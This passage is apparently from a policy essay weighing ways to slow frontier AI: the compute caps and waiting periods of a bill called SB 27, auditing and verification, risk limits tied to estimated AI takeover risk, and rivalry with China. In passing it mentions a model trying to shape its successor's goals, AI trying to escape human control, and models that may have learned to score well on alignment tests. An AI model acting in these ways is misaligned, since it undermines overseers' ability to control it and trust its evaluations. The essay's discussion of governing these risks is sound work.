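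Lifland and colleagues support the bill and have advised one of its sponsors, but they found serious loopholes. Both limits apply only to models trained with more than 10^25 operations. Training methods improve so fast that a new model below that size can probably already beat larger models old enough to be allowed after a wait of several months. A developer could also let a start-up do the research with its newest model and then find a way to benefit from the results. Independent checks of compute figures would not begin until October 2028, 18 months after the cap begins. One member of the AI Futures Project has a median forecast of May 2027 for AI that can fully automate AI research, so the checks might come far too late.

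In *Putting Pacing Into Practice*, Leicht (2026) expects governments to try to slow AI at some point and fears they will adopt a flawed method if nobody has worked out a better one. SB 27's loopholes support that concern, although legislators have time to fix them.

Verification would be hard even with auditors in place from the start. On the proposal's website, Dean and Larsen (2026) admit that their basic method would not stop a company determined to cheat, which could rent chips elsewhere or label capability research as something else. They think auditors could keep the error to about 6% with extra measures. If that means six percentage points of all compute, a company that reported 15% could actually be using 21%. That would be 40% more research compute than the cap allows, and by the AI Futures relationship the company's research would go about 30% faster.

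A waiting period has a similar problem, because auditors would need to know which model each researcher used and whether the work counted as capability research. The logs that Dean and Larsen propose would record much of this, so they could help enforce either rule.

### Limits tied to evidence of safety

Caps and waits apply to safe and dangerous models alike. Amodei also wants the government to be able to stop a company from training or using a model that crosses a capability threshold unless its safety and security have improved to match. Such a limit could delay both research and release until the company had good evidence of those improvements.

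The AI Futures Project described a version of this in August. Independent assessors with employee-level access would estimate the risk of an AI takeover from each company's planned work, and the government would cap that risk each month. In the project's example, the cap is about 1% per company, and three companies at the cap reach a combined risk of 40% after about 17 months. The project calls this enormously high, but in the same example it puts the risk at 75% if companies go at full speed. By comparison, US aviation rules allow a catastrophic failure about once in a billion flight hours.

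Unlike a compute cap, a risk limit gives companies a reason to use safer methods, such as slower designs that people can understand. If a company caught a model trying to shape its successor's goals, assessors could require the company to stop using that model, whereas a compute cap would let the company continue as long as it used few enough chips.

These proposals depend heavily on whether anyone can measure the risk. Cotra (2026), in *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, argues that researchers have no settled method for measuring how likely a powerful AI system is to try to escape human control. Companies publish alignment scores, but training may have only taught their models to do well on those tests. An assessor who can't tell a 1% risk from a 10% risk can't enforce a 1% limit. Companies would press for low estimates, and a government could use high ones to punish a company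 it disliked.

The AI Futures Project called the risk limit its best guess at the ideal system, but by December Lifland preferred compute caps for now. That seems right, because an auditor can at least count chips, if imperfectly, and researchers could use the time gained with a cap to develop better measures of risk.

### Foreign rivals and regulatory capture

A US law would not bind Chinese developers, who Amodei says are rarely more than 6 to 12 months behind. If they kept their current pace, a delay of 126 days would use up between a third and two thirds of the US lead, and a year's delay could use up all of it.

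But Chinese progress might slow too, because much of it comes from copying US models and methods. The AI Futures Project estimates that China would need about a year to catch up if US companies stopped completely. Parrack (2026), in *Can the US Afford to Pace the Frontier?*, argues that the more important US advantage is its roughly ninefold lead in AI compute, which would let US companies speed up again if necessary. This advantage depends on export controls. Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, notes that Amodei supports three bills on chips and trade for this reason and thinks the US lead is large enough for reasonable precautions.

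These arguments fit a delay of a few months much better than one of several years. Lifland thinks the US would need an agreement with China for the longer delay. The arguments also fit a cap or wait better than Patel's rule, which would put newer models on sale for foreign developers to copy. A cap or wait would leave those developers with less to copy or steal.

Axios reported in *AI leaders beg* (December 2026) that David Sacks, an adviser to President Trump, called Amodei's November plan "regulatory capture", meaning that a company is shaping regulation for its own benefit. *Behind the AI 'Extinction' Power Bid* (Ahmed, 2026) likewise accuses AI companies of using unproven warnings of extinction to justify restrictions on smaller rivals.

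Anthropic has an interest in these rules, but they mostly bind companies like Anthropic. SB 27's cap and waiting period, for example, apply only to developers that spend more than $1 billion a year on frontier research.

The effect on the leading companies' closest rivals depends on what "significantly greater capabilities" means. If regulators compare a new model with the same company's previous one, a developer trying to catch up has to wait as long as the leader, which helps preserve the leader's position. If they compare it with the best model in the industry, only the leader waits and others can catch up. Anthropic would have more to gain from the first definition, so it shouldn't choose which one applies.
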